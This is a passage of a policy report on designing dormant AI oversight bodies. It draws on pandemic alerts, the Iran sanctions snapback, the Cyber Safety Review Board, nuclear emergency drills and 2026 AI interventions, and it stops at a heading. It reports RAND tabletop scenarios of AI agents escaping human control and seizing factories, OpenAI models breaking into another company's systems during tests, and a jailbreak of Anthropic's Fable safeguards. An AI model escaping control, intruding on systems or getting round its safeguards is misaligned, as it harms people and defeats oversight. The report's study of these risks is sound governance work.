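Governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024. According to *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, more than 100 countries proposed or endorsed over 300 changes after the United States pressed for reform. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, as Burci (2026) notes in *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*. The United States had rejected them two months earlier.

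The best-known change is a new, higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". Think Global Health connects it to the slow response to COVID-19, when the regulations did not define a pandemic. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) lists conditions for this alert, including threats of spread across borders and to the capacity of health systems. A high risk of these outcomes is enough, so the director-general can act before hospitals fill.

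The new level may help with the problem of February 2020, since it gives legal meaning to "pandemic", the word that finally prompted governments to act. It doesn't address the split in January, when the members who hesitated wanted something milder than a declaration, because an outbreak must qualify as an ordinary international emergency before it can become a pandemic emergency. Designers of an AI body could avoid this gap by giving it a lower level of activation, such as a power to inspect, for when its members are worried but unsure.

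### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement. They could not rely on an ordinary resolution, because any of the Council's five permanent members could veto it, and Russia or China might do so.

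The negotiators solved this by reversing the default. Under resolution 2231, whose text the United Nations published in 2015, the procedure known as "snapback" works as follows:

- A state that takes part in the agreement notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
- The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
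- If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
- If the notifying state reports within the 30 days that the issue is resolved, the sanctions stay lifted.

A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions alone, by notifying the Council and then vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted. Germany, which has no veto, could start the procedure but would need other Council members to block that resolution. The threshold was about as low as a judgement trigger's can be, since the notifying state only had to believe that Iran had broken its commitments. The resolution that created the procedure encouraged the parties to settle their disputes first and mentioned an advisory board, but the board's opinion was not binding.

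#### The American attempt in 2020

The United States left the agreement in May 2018. In August 2020 it asked the Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire, and only the Dominican Republic voted with it. On 20 August Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was violating the agreement and claimed to have started the 30-day procedure, according to the *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work.

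The other 13 members wrote to the Council's president to object. They argued that a state that had left the agreement could no longer use a right reserved for its participants. On 25 August the president, Indonesia's ambassador, said that the members' disagreement prevented any further action.

The American ambassador set out the opposing case in Craft (2020), *Letter dated 21 August 2020*. Resolution 2231 lists the participants by name, including the United States. Its drafters could have limited the right to countries "currently" participating, but they did not. They had evidently thought about who should have the power, because they added the word "State" to the paragraph on notification, which excluded the European Union. Craft also argued that the nuclear agreement was a political arrangement that did not legally bind its members, so leaving it broke no obligation, and that only the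 Council could change the text of its own resolution.

Read literally, the resolution gives Craft a strong case, but this made almost no difference. The United States announced in September 2020 that the sanctions were back, and most other governments ignored the announcement. In February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the letters, as VOA reported. Although the procedure required no vote, it depended on other countries accepting that the state that started it was entitled to do so.

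#### The European activation in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025. All three still belonged to the agreement, so they did not face the objection raised against the United States, which had left it. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, four members voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. Russia said there were no legal, political or procedural grounds for the procedure. The United Kingdom replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant.

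A week later Russia and China proposed extending the agreement by six months to allow more time for talks. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that the proposal failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September because of the reversed default. Under the Council's ordinary rules, Russia and China could have vetoed them despite nine votes in favour.

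The procedure took a month, but France's representative dated Iran's breaches to 2019, so the activation lag was about six years, almost all of it before the notification. The three governments had reasons to wait, since they hoped to negotiate and Iran had warned in 2015 that it would stop honouring the agreement if sanctions came back. They stopped waiting partly because the right to restore sanctions under the resolution would expire on 18 October 2025. To use it in time, they had to give notice by about mid-September.

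An expiry date can prompt officials to act when they might otherwise have waited. The British ambassador said her government had offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. The threat was therefore useful in bargaining before it was carried out, though Iran did not accept the offer.

#### A revived committee without members

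In 2006 the Security Council created a committee under resolution 1737 to supervise the sanctions. A panel of independent experts helped the committee by investigating violations. The committee became defunct after the 2015 nuclear agreement, but Western governments say the events of September 2025 automatically revived both it and the panel.

Russia and China say that neither exists. They consider the European notification invalid, so in their view resolution 2231 expired as planned on 18 October 2025 and took the whole subject off the Council's agenda. Russia argued in a March 2026 meeting that resolution 1737 had lost its force long ago. Under resolution 2231, however, the expiry would not occur if the old sanctions had already returned. Both sides can therefore cite the same text, and they reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether the notification was valid. Resolution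 2231 names no court or arbitrator to settle that question.

Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) shows how far the dispute spread. The Council could not agree on who should chair its committees. In March 2026 the United States, as Council president, scheduled a briefing on the Iran committee's work, and Russia and China responded by blocking the Council's programme for the month. The briefing went ahead on 12 March after a vote of 11 to 2 with two abstentions. The vote was procedural, so no member could veto it. But the committee decides by consensus. In April Russia and China opposed an American request to update the list of sanctioned people and organisations, and rejected the experts whom UN officials had proposed for the panel.

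The panel's authorisation lasted only a year, while the committee has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. On 10 September 2026 the committee still had no chair and the panel had no members, The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports. A week later 11 members of the Council voted to renew the panel, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution, so the panel ended without having started work. By then the Council had gone a full year without experts, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026).

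Western governments maintain that the sanctions themselves, which freeze Iranian assets, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, remain in force. In *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026), published on 1 October, the British ambassador called them binding on every UN member but conceded that the Council would find it harder to do its job without the panel.

The drafters in 2015 ensured that no veto could stop the sanctions on Iran from being restored, but appointing the experts to monitor them still required everyone's agreement. The American deputy ambassador accused Russia and China of blocking experts who might have reported on the two countries' dealings with Iran, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Russia said the panel had no legal basis. Whichever explanation is right, countries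 that an investigation might have embarrassed had a say in whether it started.

France and its allies could set up a monitoring team outside the UN, as a group of countries did after a Russian veto ended the expert panel on North Korea in 2024. Such a team could publish its findings, though it would lack the Security Council's authority.

An AI treaty with an automatic pause would need automatic staffing too. When they signed, the parties could approve a roster of inspectors, similar to the WHO's roster of experts, who would serve until the parties agreed to replace them. A country that wanted to obstruct the pause would then have to win support for removing inspectors, instead of just refusing to approve them.

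### The US Cyber Safety Review Board

In late 2020 investigators discovered that Russian state hackers had used software from SolarWinds, an American company, to enter the networks of government agencies and businesses. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order creating the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major cyber incidents and recommend improvements. Its members would come from government and private companies. The president or the Secretary of Homeland Security could convene the board, and it would also meet after any incident serious enough for the government to form a special coordination group.

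The board had less power than most dormant bodies would need. SecurityWeek notes that its members were volunteers and that it had no regulatory or enforcement authority. Companies could refuse to give it evidence. Otherwise it closely resembled a dormant body, since it had a standing membership and took up a case only when officials asked it to.

Biden's order directed the board to begin with SolarWinds. The board instead began with Log4j, widely used software in which researchers had found a serious flaw in December 2021. ProPublica reports that the board never investigated SolarWinds, for reasons experts consider unclear. The board's second review covered Lapsus$, a group of hackers that had broken into several large companies, and its third covered a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service.

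An early review of the SolarWinds hack might have exposed weaknesses in how Microsoft handled security before the 2023 intrusion, because the SolarWinds hackers had also exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product. Nobody can show that a review would have prevented the 2023 attack, which used a different method. But the government had a specific event, a written instruction to investigate it and a board able to do the work, and no investigation took place. Only the administration that had issued the instruction could enforce it, so Congress and the public could do little except complain.

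The board could not order Microsoft to change, but its detailed public review gave the company a reason to. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". In June 2024 Microsoft's president accepted responsibility before Congress for the failings the board had identified.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security issued a memo ending all memberships of the department's advisory committees with immediate effect. One of these committees, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was investigating how Chinese hackers had entered American telephone networks. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reports that the board lost its members from outside government, while Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025)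 reports that it lost all its members. In the memo, the acting Secretary referred to eliminating the misuse of resources and, according to TechTarget, told the outgoing members they were welcome to reapply.

The same memo dismissed all the members of the department's AI Safety and Security Board, which had advised it on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. There is therefore a direct precedent for a new administration dismissing AI advisers.

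Biden could create the cyber board quickly by executive order because he did not need a vote in Congress, but the next administration did not need one to remove its members either. Opponents of the Medicare board had to pass a law to abolish it, which took eight years. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security had asked Congress to give the cyber board a permanent legal basis and some power to demand evidence, but Congress had not done so.

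Fixed terms in a statute would have made it harder to dismiss the board's members, but they would not have forced the board to review SolarWinds. That would have required the law to give someone outside the department, such as a congressional committee, the right to demand a review. An AI oversight body would need both protections.

Several senators later called for the board's return in a letter quoted in Augusta Free Press' *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*. They listed SolarWinds among the incidents the board had examined, although it never carried out that review. If the board's supporters could make that mistake, most voters probably didn't notice that the review was missing.

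### Emergency powers across countries

Officials in these cases were slow to act or never acted, but research on national constitutions points to the opposite danger. Around nine in ten constitutions contain rules for emergencies, and the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared their effects in *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022). They measured how easily each constitution lets the executive declare an emergency and how many advantages the executive gains by doing so. They used regressions to relate these rules to the number of deaths from natural disasters, allowing for the severity of each disaster.

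Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in comparable disasters where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They also found that basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Their preferred explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power.

The results do not prove that the constitutional rules caused the deaths. A country whose constitution favours the executive may also have weak local government or poor hospitals, and a regression can adjust for such differences only if researchers can measure them. Natural disasters also differ from a model that has escaped its developer's control, because an emergency order cannot stop an earthquake. The findings about rights seem more relevant to AI, because they concern how governments behave once they have emergency powers.

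Incentives also help to explain the WHO's hesitation. A director-general who declares an emergency gains almost no authority and angers the affected countries, so he or she is tempted to wait. A president who gains wide powers over a rival's business, by contrast, has reason to declare an emergency too soon. An AI law could reduce both temptations by ensuring that the people who decide to activate an oversight body don't benefit from activating it. Under the hypothetical Model Suspension Panel, for instance, members who vote for a suspension get no larger budget, no control over the developer's technology and no share of any fine.

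### Three forms of dispute

#### Disputes over the facts

The WHO committee's split in January 2020 lasted only a week, because new cases ended the disagreement. The committee had also decided to meet again within about ten days, which limited the harm from hesitating. A similar rule could require an AI panel that votes against activation to set a date for its next vote, although ten days would be far too long for a danger that doubled daily.

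More evidence does not settle every case of this kind. During the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, emergency committees advised against declaring an emergency three times before supporting a declaration in July 2019. In June 2019, after cases had appeared in Uganda, the committee agreed that the outbreak was an extraordinary event but thought that the risk of wider spread was low and that a declaration might do economic harm. Its members were weighing the consequences of a declaration as well as the facts of the outbreak. A law could separate these questions by having technical experts decide whether the triggering event has occurred and other officials choose the response.

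#### Disputes over who may declare

The Iranian procedure left little room for argument about facts, because the notifying state only had to believe that Iran was at fault. The dispute in 2020 was instead about whether the United States was still a participant. The drafters had listed the countries by name but had not said what would happen if one left.

AI laws could easily contain similar gaps. Under the FRONTIER Act, if a developer dismissed its private assessor and the assessor referred a danger to the Secretary of Commerce the next day, the developer might argue that the referral had no legal force. The law could preserve the assessor's right to refer for a year after the contract ends. It should also provide for an official who resigns, a panel with vacant seats and a testing institute that the government has merged into another agency.

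If several parties could each activate the body alone, losing any one of them would matter less. France, Germany and the United Kingdom could still use the Iranian procedure after the United States had left. Like a voting rule that lets any one member act, this reduces missed activations but increases false ones.

#### Disputes over whether the body exists

This dispute did the most lasting damage to the Iran committee. Anyone who denies that a body exists can contest each new action it takes, and Russia and China opposed the committee's briefing, report, list and experts on the ground that it did not exist.

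National courts can limit the problem, as Judge Diamond did for the Nassau board within three weeks. An AI treaty would have to provide something similar by naming a tribunal in advance and giving it a short deadline to rule. Otherwise, a government that disliked a pause could deny that it had legally begun, and that country's developers would have an incentive to agree.

A law that lapses unless legislators renew it, as Mehta proposes, gives opponents a date to wait for. The law could let an activation begun before the expiry date continue until its own time limit, with its staff and budget intact. The European governments had such a rule for the sanctions on Iran, but it did not secure the experts' appointments.

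## Drills and simulated crises

A dormant body can keep its members and legal powers and still fail to act in time because nobody has practised. American nuclear plants provide decades of evidence on this problem. Each must maintain an emergency response organisation, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines as the staff on shift plus the people who join them at the plant's emergency centres. AI crisis exercises are newer and simpler, and mainly show what officials would lack in a real crisis.

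### From an instrument reading to a staffed centre

The NRC's *Emergency Classification* lists four classes of emergency. The Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level* explains what each one means:

- An unusual event calls for greater awareness.
- An alert poses no threat to the public, but staff go to the emergency centres in case conditions get worse.
- In a site area emergency, equipment needed to control the accident has failed or probably will.
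- In a general emergency, the public will probably need protection, such as evacuation.

Each class has emergency action levels, which are observable conditions that the plant sets in advance. Plants can base them on NRC-endorsed guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group. For a radioactive release, the usual levels are based on doses to someone at the site boundary of 0.1 millisieverts (roughly a chest X-ray) for an alert, 1 for a site area emergency and 10 for a general emergency. The plant converts these doses into readings on its own monitors, so operators can compare a reading with a table without knowing what caused the release. They may declare an emergency on their own judgement if the table does not cover the situation.

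Suppose that a monitor on a ventilation stack passes its alert level at 2:00 and stays there. Under the time limits given by the NRC, and federal staffing guidance from 2019, the latest times for each step would be:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 2:15 | The reading has lasted 15 minutes, so the trigger has occurred |
| 2:30 | The plant declares an alert |
| 2:45 | The plant has notified the state and county |
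| 3:30 | The plant has notified the NRC, and the first extra staff have arrived |
| 4:00 | The remaining emergency staff have arrived |

The declaration takes at most half an hour and full staffing two hours, compared with ten days for the invented Model Suspension Panel. AI companies also have much longer to report an incident. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

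Nuclear plants can declare an emergency quickly partly because a manager already on shift can do it alone, and partly because nobody has to explain the reading first. An AI oversight body could copy the second feature. If OpenAI had made unexplained traffic from a sealed test environment an action level, the traffic its engineers noticed in May 2026 would have brought investigators together two months before the July audit. A false alert would take them an evening's work, so the threshold could be low.

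According to Zhang and colleagues, China's 2025 guidelines for generative AI services already include a similar scale, with four levels of incident severity, but leave the response largely to the companies. Any AI scale would be less reliable than the nuclear one, because nobody can yet calculate the harm from a burst of network traffic the way physicists can calculate a radiation dose from a monitor reading.

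### How well the plants perform

NRC inspectors watch an exercise at each plant every two years. Under an NRC inspection procedure, a late notification counts as a failure to comply if the plant could have prevented the delay, for instance by keeping its telephone lists up to date.

The plants also score their own drills. They count how often staff classify an emergency correctly, notify the authorities on time and recommend the right protection for the public. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) estimates that a plant with one reactor would produce about 60 scored decisions a year. If fewer than 90% are correct over two years, the NRC increases its oversight.

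That threshold came from exercises between 1994 and 1997, in which the NRC estimated 51 failures in about 1,410 decisions, a success rate of 96%. The true rate may have been lower, because the NRC assumed that each exercise contained ten decisions and counted a decision as correct unless an inspector had reported a problem.

A plant can protect its score by holding more drills, since three mistakes in 20 decisions give a score of 85%, but the same three in 60 give 95%. The NRC accepted this because it wanted staff to become proficient. It was more worried that a plant might coach the same few people through "dress rehearsals" every year, so it also tracks the share of key emergency staff who take part in drills and expects at least 80%.

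Equipment can deteriorate even if people practise. The NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant, Units 1 and 2* describes a 2025 finding that the Tennessee plant lost a required emergency function because it had not properly dealt with broken loudspeakers. The NRC rated the problem White, the second-lowest of four levels of seriousness. A newer indicator counts each time an emergency centre loses an important function for more than a week without a substitute.

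Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* reports that 90 of the 95 operating reactors are in the top performance category, but that rating covers all of safety and security, not just emergencies.

This record suggests that people can stay practised for an emergency that may never come. It is weaker evidence that they would perform as well in a real accident. There have been too few serious accidents for a better test, so the NRC checked its drill scores against earlier judgements of which plants were getting worse at emergency preparation. The plants' emergency staff also work with the reactor every day, which gives them an advantage over a dormant AI body.

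Reactor owners also have a strong reason to pay for preparation. Under the federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, a reactor can get a licence to run at up to 5% of its power without a federal review of emergency preparations outside the plant, but a full-power licence requires that review. A legislature could similarly forbid the largest training runs until the AI oversight body had passed a drill. Developers would then want the body to be ready, whereas Medicare's suppliers wanted their board abolished. The risk is that a government could stop AI development just by neglecting the body.

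### AI exercises in 2025 and 2026

Starting in spring 2025, the research organisation RAND ran four sessions of an exercise about AI agents that escape human control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They met in groups of 11 to 14 and played members of the National Security Council committee that advises the president. One group consisted entirely of current or former officials, while another had only one.

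In the first round, the participants heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack without human control. The agents were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories. Their motives were unknown.

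Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation, so the exercise cannot show how long a real decision would take. It also cannot show whether investigators could identify the attacker within a week, because RAND supplied the attacker's identity.

In all four sessions, the participants struggled to choose a response without knowing who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it from further action, including around Taiwan. If AI agents had escaped, they wanted China's help to secure networks and stop the spread. They could not easily do both. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. A dormant body could prepare those orders first, because it could issue them before anyone had identified the attacker.

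The participants also wanted to shut down dangerous machines but didn't know which ones the government could switch off separately, or whether it could coordinate a large shutdown. They would have needed help from many companies, some of them abroad. One group realised that the AI agents might have compromised the telephone and computer networks it would use to ask for that help. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous.

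*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) had already found that there was no clear threshold for when a loss of control should start an emergency response.

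The government in the European scenario had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. The government also depended on the developer's account of the risks. In the second round, a rival released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards, and the government lost the influence it had over the first company. These officials had a conflict of interest and too little information, as would a commerce secretary deciding whether to shut down a leading company's model.

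Unclear responsibility can also slow a response. In a NATO exercise described by the think tank FDD (2026), an observer found that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". Participants in different time zones struggled to coordinate. In a US Army exercise with executives from 14 technology companies, AI-driven attacks adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than people could respond. Breaking Defense reports that the Army's principal cyber adviser asked afterwards whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation. A body that expects such attacks needs to decide beforehand which orders its staff may issue without waiting for a vote.

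In a desk study, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 government capabilities, such as containing a model or coordinating with other countries, against a range of imagined AI crises. They judged that governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each worked 96% of the time, like the decisions in the nuclear exercises, and failures were independent, all 12 would work only 61% of the time.

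The ratings are tentative. The research team did the rating itself, with at most two people per case, and rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities it had listed. But coordination ranked highly under most of the decision rules the team tried, and naming a lead institution for each type of crisis requires few resources.

### The limits of simulated crises

An exercise can reveal a missing contact, an unclear rule or a slow step, because those problems exist even when the crisis isn't real. It reveals much less about how people behave under pressure. One participant in a NATO simulation told the Financial Times that a game cannot reproduce the emotion of wartime (*Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation*). Even the full-day exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in 2025 was too short to exhaust people as a crisis lasting weeks would (CIGI, *AI National Security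 Scenarios*). Participants in a discussion exercise also don't risk losing an election or being sued by a developer.

Exercises also provide no evidence of how often crises will occur. In October, Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophe. Lawson (2026) objected in *The Day After 2* that news coverage treats such scenarios as evidence that the threat is real. The objection is sound, since RAND's agents escaped only because RAND wrote the scenario that way. Exercises should not be used to estimate how likely a danger is, but that is no reason to stop holding them.

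The choice of scenario also affects what a body prepares for. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of 15 American national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials derived from them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in RAND sessions about AI and biological threats asked for better disease surveillance. A body that always rehearsed for an escaped model might be unprepared for an epidemic. CSIS's *Red Kraken* recommends varying the warning time and how far companies cooperate, which would test whether a plan depends on a helpful developer.

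None of these AI exercises measured whether practice improves performance, and each RAND group played the scenario only once. RAND plans to run it again with some groups able to identify the attacker quickly, which should show whether this changes their decisions. A regular programme, such as the one Mehta proposes, could also compare the same officials' performance from year to year.

### Minimum standby capacity

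The evidence supports five basic preparations, though not equally well. Each needs a practical test while the body is dormant.

| Preparation | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Named members with deputies | The revived Iran panel had no experts; the Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members | Call everyone without warning and count who answers within an hour |
| Security clearances | Mostly inference, since exercise organisers simply gave players the intelligence | Have each member read a classified report every quarter |
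| Standing access to information | European officials depended on the developer's account | Request a day's logs and time the reply |
| Money that needs no new vote | Mostly inference, since the exercises did not test funding | Hire an outside expert from the emergency fund |
| Rehearsed orders | RAND's participants did not know what they could shut down | Suspend a harmless test model through the real channels |

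Deputies can make a panel much easier to reach in a crisis. If the invented panel's chief engineer and five members each have a 70% chance of being reachable within an hour, there is only a 59% chance of reaching the engineer and at least the three members needed for activation. Giving each of them an equally reachable deputy raises this to 90%. Deputies also reduce the chance that only three members answer, in which case all three would have to agree.

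Those people must also be available. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC required plants to check that emergency staff had no other duties that would prevent them from responding, according to a rule published on GovInfo. An AI body that borrowed its engineers from a safety institute could lose them in a crisis, because the institute would need them too.

The panel's staff of eight would be just enough for a basic watch. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time staff once leave is included, which leaves three people to maintain contacts, examine logs and organise drills. Using an existing government centre that never closes would be cheaper. The NRC's headquarters operations officer receives both emergency and routine reports, so the reporting system gets regular use.

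There is less direct evidence for preparing clearances and funding in advance, but both are hard to arrange quickly. A background check can take months, and a legislature might debate funding for a week while a model spreads. Emergency funding also needs a spending limit and a later audit, because the body could otherwise activate itself to escape its ordinary budget.

To rehearse an order, the body needs to have it carried out. It could ask a developer to run a harmless model on a few machines, order its suspension and measure how long every copy takes to stop. It should then practise restoring the service, because many activations will be false alarms. Such a drill would reveal a wrong telephone number or a forgotten copy, which participants in a two-hour discussion could easily miss.

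The body should publish its response times and attendance so that legislators notice if it is being neglected. It should keep specific weaknesses secret, as the NRC does with its results on plant security, until it has fixed them.

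## AI interventions from 2023 to 2026 and the disputes over them

Real attempts to restrain a frontier developer happen under pressure that exercises lack. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two AI models, and the company switched them off for everyone. A month later, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own tests were responsible. The other three cases concern OpenAI's board, a panel meant to verify a technical breakthrough, and companies' own thresholds.

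None of these five cases involved a dormant body, and they are too few to show how often an order would be late or mistaken. They also include only interventions that became public, so they would leave out any case where an official quietly persuaded a company to delay a model. But a single case can show that a particular failure is possible, and these are documented well enough to show roughly where things went wrong.

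### Two earlier checks on OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board controlled the company and had a clear legal right to dismiss him. But within days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned as chief executive within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

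There is only weak evidence that the OpenAI board's dismissal of an executive was a failed attempt to slow down dangerous AI, although people often describe it that way. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, rather than concern about safety or the pace of development. The case is more useful as evidence of the limits of the board's power. The board could dismiss an executive but could not keep the staff, and it gave them few reasons to accept its decision. A public body would be in a stronger position, because its order would still apply to a team that moved to another company in the same country.

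In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on something closer to a dormant body. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This was a judgement trigger with an outside activation authority, but it would only have changed the companies' commercial rights, for example by ending OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft.

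The companies appear never to have named the panel's members. In April 2026 they revised their agreement so that the payments would run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's progress toward general intelligence, which removed the main reason to convene a panel.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, went to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards to block dangerous requests. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that allowed developers to volunteer their new models for government examination before release. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and they had not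 objected.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a White House call about another subject, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day and also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

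According to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m. The activation lag, measured from Jassy's call, was therefore about a day, compared with ten days for the hypothetical Model Suspension Panel.

The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The letter was the first export control to target specific AI models, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*.

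#### The reported reasons

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not specify the national security concern. Anthropic understood from conversations with officials that the reason was the jailbreak, which it described as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

The White House may have had other reasons. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that would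 get Mythos, and Anthropic had later told them it was adding about 50 more.

These reasons would require different remedies. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak by improving Fable's safeguards, but that would do nothing about a foreign group that already had access to Mythos.

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes a post by David Sacks, a presidential adviser. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. A senior official quoted by IAPP called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had made clear that this launch would be the first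 test of the new executive order. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said that the first call had included no details.

The government's position had some merit. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and Fable's safeguards kept the public from using its hacking abilities. Officials who heard that someone had bypassed those safeguards had reason to act before they fully understood the problem.

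But the public could not tell whether this was the real motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. If the government had measured Fable against a published standard, outsiders could have checked whether officials would have treated another company the same way.

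#### Whether the danger was real

Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had obtained from Fable. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some outside evidence supports it. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both Anthropic's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

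The order therefore looks like a false activation when viewed as a response to the jailbreak. Nobody outside the government can judge whether the suspected Chinese access justified it. Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the model's risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

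A false activation can still be a reasonable decision if the order might have prevented enough harm. But if attackers could get 95% of the same help from other models, the 2% activation threshold in the earlier example would rise to about 29%. Officials therefore most needed to find out whether other models had the same abilities, and they could have started by running Amazon's prompts on those models.

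Such comparisons can also fail when the leading models share a dangerous ability. If every one of them could help criminals attack a power grid, no single model would add much to the danger, and a trigger based on added ability would never operate. Addressing Jassy's concern about the whole industry would require a trigger based on total risk.

#### The legal basis

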